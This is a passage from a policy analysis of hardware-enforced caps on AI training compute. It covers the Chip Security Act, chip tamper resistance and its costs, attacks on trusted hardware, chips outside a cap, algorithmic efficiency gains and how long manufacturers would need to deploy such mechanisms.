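The choice is especially difficult for a training cap. A cap in an expiring update would end whenever the key-holders failed to renew it, and owners could go back to a baseline without a cap. A cap in the baseline would last, but governments could not lower it as algorithms improved unless the owners consented.

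Open designs and shared keys answer a large part of Nvidia's objection. They would make a hidden backdoor harder to place and prevent one government from acting alone. They would not protect against an accidental flaw that nobody had noticed, which would be present in every chip with the same design. No arrangement can both guarantee owners continued use of their chips and let the authorities stop that use in an emergency, so the key-holders have to decide which matters more before the chips leave the factory.

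### The Chip Security Act as a practical test

These arguments also arise over the Chip Security Act, whose much less ambitious mechanism concerns the location of chips and would not cap computation.

In early May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters (2025) about plans for a bill that would have regulators track exported chips and would also stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. The bill that Foster and seven other House members introduced on 15 May focused on location. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, had already introduced a Senate version.

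The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year after the bill became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip had been illegally diverted, as far as practicable and using techniques already feasible when the law took effect.

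The term "mechanism" is broad enough to include software, firmware and hardware, but also companies' own declarations and periodic inspections of the sites where the chips are supposed to be. The strictest option would make a chip signal its location when it comes online, which could use the delay-based check described earlier. The Commerce Department would decide which option to require, so the law might not lead to any new feature on the chip.

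Rehman, a blogger who supports stronger controls, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could move the evidence first. Rehman also complains that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version, and suspects that pressure from the chip industry is the reason.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster described Nvidia's position differently to MIT Technology Review in November. He said that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded, "yeah, of course we can do this".

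Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account, but its public statements are consistent with it. Nvidia had already called software-based location checks technically feasible to develop, and in December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. On 2 December 2026, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

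The association has a stronger case when it calls the technology untested. A prototype on a few H100s does not show that location checks will work on large numbers of chips in many countries, with owners trying to defeat them. Trade associations want companies to validate the technology at a global scale before any law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because no one can validate the checks at that scale until companies deploy them. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology also back the bill. Perlo (2026) reports in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* that they argue it would make US chip companies more competitive, the opposite of what the industry's lobbyists predict.

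China has continued to object. In July 2026, after reports that senators would add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of "weaponising" trade and technology. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the embassy also warned of arbitrary damage to global supply chains.

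The bill was close to becoming law by early December 2026. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but as of 4 December it had not released the final text of this one. If the March deadline survived and the bill became law in December, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

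Even then, the law would do little to support a training cap. The requirement Rehman quotes applies to chips abroad, so it does not cover the data centres that American developers run at home. A location check also cannot show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia would pass whether its user was there or connecting from Shanghai. And a developer with chips in permitted countries could train a model of any size.

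Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, with a check before a chip could connect. The bill would revive the second part of the 2025 plan and bring the dispute over off-switches before Congress. The government could then refuse permission to a smuggler, but the bill would not by itself enforce a training cap.

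## Whether a cap would hold: tampering, uncovered chips and timing

A developer who wanted to exceed a training cap could tamper with the chips that enforce it, or train on chips without the mechanism. Manufacturers would also need years to get a new mechanism into most of the world's AI chips, and AI is changing quickly.

### When the attacker owns the chip

How strong the protection must be depends on who might attack it. CNAS describes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on attacks and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend heavily and do not care whether they are caught.

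Petrie and Aarne assign AI companies that are subject to domestic regulation to the covert setting. Such a company would have to limit knowledge of its tampering to a few trusted employees, although dozens of people at Volkswagen took part in its scheme to cheat emissions tests. A state secretly violating a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to tampering, and a state openly breaking the treaty could assign thousands.

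Unlike an outside hacker, all of these attackers physically possess the chips, so they can ruin some while learning how to defeat the mechanism, then use what they learned on the rest. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the microscopes that reveal a chip's circuits and the ion beams that alter them are getting cheaper, though the growing complexity of chips makes a particular circuit harder to find.

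Building a restriction into a chip is much easier than stopping the owner from removing it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes small circuits that slow a chip by limiting its use of memory. In simulations, some cut performance by up to 80%. But the design assumes that even an attacker with physical access to the chip cannot alter its hardware.

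### Casings that reveal tampering or respond to it

A tamper-evident casing shows an inspector that somebody has interfered with a chip, though the chip keeps working. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but an owner would find it hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

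Random sampling makes large-scale tampering especially risky. If an owner has altered 10,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000, an inspector who examines 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only 1,000, the chance falls to about 40%, and the inspector would have to examine about 300 chips to raise it to 95%. But at the rate used earlier, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every altered chip and that the owner cannot hide any.

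Tamper evidence also depends on governments letting inspectors in and responding to what they find, so it would do little to restrain a state that had decided to break the cap openly. Against such a state, the casing would have to be tamper-responsive, meaning that interference makes the device erase its keys or disable itself. Sensors could detect a break in a fine electrical mesh around the chip and trigger a damaging surge of voltage. A battery would keep the sensors running if the owner cut the power.

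Companies already sell casings of this kind for small processors that handle cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the top rating under the US government's FIPS 140 security standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

AI chips are much harder to enclose, partly because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. A casing that fits between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. A casing that surrounds both must let air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any direct line of sight, or sealing the coolant in a closed loop that transfers its heat at the casing wall.

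Secure casings also make repairs harder. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Letting technicians open a casing makes it less secure, but if they cannot open it, a minor fault means losing everything inside. Manufacturers could put spare chips in each casing, at extra cost. Larger casings are easier to design because they do not have to fit closely around a particular chip, but they are more likely to contain a failed chip, and an attacker who opens one gets many chips at once.

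False alarms matter more as clusters grow. If each casing gave a false alarm once a century on average, a cluster with 100,000 casings would have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. Each one might mean an inspection if the casing is tamper-evident, and would mean replacing the chip if the casing destroys it.

### What it would cost to alter thousands of chips

Petrie and Aarne conclude from published research that the best casings are very difficult to defeat, but they concede that states can probably do it and that the cost per device is hard to estimate.

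That cost matters because an owner who had to alter chips one by one would need to alter a great many. At the earlier rate, 10,000 altered chips would take about nine and a half months to do 10^26 FLOP. Altering them would cost $10 million at $1,000 a chip, which a large AI company could easily afford. At $100,000 a chip, it would cost $1 billion, which might deter a company but not necessarily a government that expected a decisive advantage. Labour could be a tighter limit than money. If each chip took a specialist one working day, 100 specialists would need about five months to alter all 10,000.

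Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, is more confident that such attacks would not scale. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari judges that altering thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for a highly capable state. Neither view is based on a measured cost of attacking an enclosed AI chip. CNAS recommended a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of current AI chips, which could begin to provide evidence.

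Petrie's embedded off-switches would make tampering harder because an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks on each chip. But Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against attackers who induce faults or infer secrets from a circuit's power use. Payment cards need considerable extra circuitry for such defences.

An attacker who found one break that worked on every chip would not have to alter each one. In one design, damaging the casing destroys the key the chip needs to decrypt its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained one usable copy of that firmware could unlock every such chip, and that one rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. A flaw in the code that checks the rules could be just as useful to an attacker.

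The FLOP log might have a similar weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker who compromised one device could use its keys to forge data from the devices that send to it. In principle, a compromised device might also pass on a nearly finished model with a log that showed little computation. Other chips would then accept the model and continue training it, so the developer could evade the cap by altering only a few devices.

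Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of tamper-proof chips. Protection would have to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and other private groups, and make cheating by states detectable. This standard is realistic for an agreement that relies on verification, but it would not guarantee how chips are used in the future, as flexHEG's designers want automatic enforcement to do, because an owner who did not mind being caught could still remove the restriction.

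### Breaks in trusted hardware and flaws in software

Recent attacks on trusted execution environments show that products not designed to resist tampering by their owners can be cheap to break. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors. They needed physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. The keys let them forge attestations, including some that Nvidia's protection for AI chips relies on. A few weeks earlier, the *Battering RAM* team, which included researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, had defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost about $50.

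Other attacks need no physical access. In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center published *StackWarp*, an attack that let someone with full control of a server's software interfere with work inside AMD's protected environment. AMD released a fix.

None of these attacks broke a tamper-responsive casing around an AI chip, and manufacturers generally do not promise that their confidential-computing products will withstand sophisticated physical attacks. The attacks therefore provide little evidence about how well a flexHEG would resist tampering. They are more worrying for plans that rely on the features of existing chips, because a forged attestation could conceal the computation that a regulator wanted to count.

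An attacker could also exploit software flaws, some of which automated tools can find. Ansari cites work in which such tools rediscovered flaws in small trusted execution environments that people had previously found only by manual analysis. A chip owner who found a flaw in the rule-checking code would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

Defenders can respond with formal verification, which proves mathematically that code has certain properties. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove every component secure in every relevant situation, but they think verifying the most security-critical parts may be worth the effort.

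A guarantee processor is a good candidate for formal verification because its code would be fairly small and open. But a proof covers only the specified properties. It would not reveal a loophole in the rule itself or stop an owner from altering the circuit that runs the code.

### Compromise in the factory

An attacker who changed the design or the manufacturing process could weaken a whole production run before any chip reached its owner. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips. Under a treaty, some of the states most tempted to cheat might also help design the device. Petrie and Aarne worry that such a state could argue for a casing with a weakness that only its own specialists knew how to exploit.

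*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines threats to chips from design through manufacture and finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips that would do the most harm if compromised. Neutral bodies could carry out some of the checks without exposing manufacturers' secrets.

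Aarne and Petrie describe what such layers could look like for guarantee processors. An international body could lock factory machines so that they made only the approved design, watch production through cameras, and have laboratories image the finished chips in detail. Security researchers would also receive randomly chosen devices to attack. To get a backdoor past these checks, a state would have to secretly compromise several machines, send the affected chips to a laboratory it controlled, and hope that the final tests missed them. The checks would need access to the factory, so they could not be applied to chips already in use.

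### Chips outside the cap

Even perfectly secure hardware mechanisms would not enforce a cap on a developer who used chips without them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are making more and more such chips, so each year of delay adds to the stock that a government would have to find or modify.

Uncovered chips would provide a shrinking share of total computing power as new chips were installed. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that growth continued and every new chip from a certain date had the mechanism, older chips would provide about 43% of the total after one year and 8% after three. But 100,000 of those older chips could still perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

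Governments could try to retrofit older chips, for example with new firmware or a replacement network card. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a system that engineers could add to existing hardware so that rival states could check each other's computation. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and includes a request for engineers to point out mistakes. The system would not cover chips hidden from inspectors.

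Manufacturers outside an agreement are a longer-term problem. Huawei already makes AI chips, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Ansari finds that experts disagree about how far behind China is. Some place it generations behind in important equipment, while others see its chips approaching recent Western designs. A cap could cover Chinese chips if China agreed to it. Otherwise it would mainly restrain the customers of companies that complied. Some developers might also turn to consumer graphics cards, which workshops were reportedly converting for data-centre use in 2023.

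Uncovered chips would be easier to hide if they did not have to sit in one place. Ansari reports that startups have used chips on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds, to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with frontier training, but if they can, they will weaken the fixed set.

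They would also weaken the proposed delay of a few seconds on outside data, which was meant to stop two covered clusters from sharing a run. The computers that trained one distributed model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The delay would have to be much longer to work against a run like that, which would inconvenience developers who follow the rules.

### Getting more from each FLOP

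The faster training methods and data improve, the sooner a fixed cap would lose its force. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han found that over the period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient.

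If those gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold, or nearly a doubling every year. To hold capabilities steady, a regulator would then have to cut the cap almost in half each year. Each cut would also make uncovered chips more useful. At a cap of 10^25 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the limit in 29 days.

The figures are uncertain for the largest models because Patel and Han's biggest runs used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more as training runs grow, so the gains at the frontier could be larger. But a working cap would prevent developers from using any improvement that helps only in training runs above the cap.

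*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, uses data from OpenAI to analyse how well 13 of its models predicted code they had not seen. Their prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Plotting error against release date doesn't show how much of the faster fall came from better methods and how much from more computation, because both reduce error.

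A cap would have blocked progress that came from larger runs but not progress that came from better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks that more efficient use of computation accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a more mixed explanation, in which OpenAI fixed problems that had held back its pretraining, applied two years of research at once, and then used previously unused computing power.

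The measure also leaves out part of the progress because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A FLOP cap could count both training stages, but it would not count the extra computation a developer uses to get better answers from a finished model unless governments wrote a separate rule for that.

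### How long chip makers would need

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add a mechanism to all leading chip designs. They then allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's work, for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. CNAS gives a similar range for developing a mechanism and, according to Ansari, a further four years for wide deployment.

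| Estimate | Development | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| CNAS authors | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |

If the leading chip makers had started in December 2026, Petrie and Aarne's range would run from the second half of 2030 to late 2034.

Under a cap, displacing older chips may take longer than even the upper estimate of 3.9 years. The range of 2.7 to 3.9 years is how long older chips remain useful at the frontier if training runs keep growing. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that displacement would take longer if growth slowed. A cap is meant to stop runs from growing, so older chips could still be used to break it until they wore out or somebody removed them.

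FlexHEG's designers chose 2027 as their target because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use them long afterwards. In April 2026, Ansari still listed flexHEG among mechanisms without working prototypes, so full integration into leading chips during 2027 looks unachievable. A replacement network card or new firmware could arrive sooner, but would be easier for the owner to tamper with.

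Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in all and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were the least mature. The ratings of those most relevant to a training cap show the gap:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Usable now |
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Needs research |
| Proving how a model was trained by replaying parts of the run | Needs research |
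| FlexHEG records and embedded off-switches | Needs research |
| Limiting links between chips in the hardware | Speculative |
| Requiring several governments to approve each run | Speculative |

Inspections are the main exception, since a treaty would need them and governments could start them now. But they take a lot of labour, and inspectors cannot watch a data centre continuously. Ansari also warns that governments can require the more ambitious mechanisms only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration could weaken during the years it takes to develop the mechanisms.
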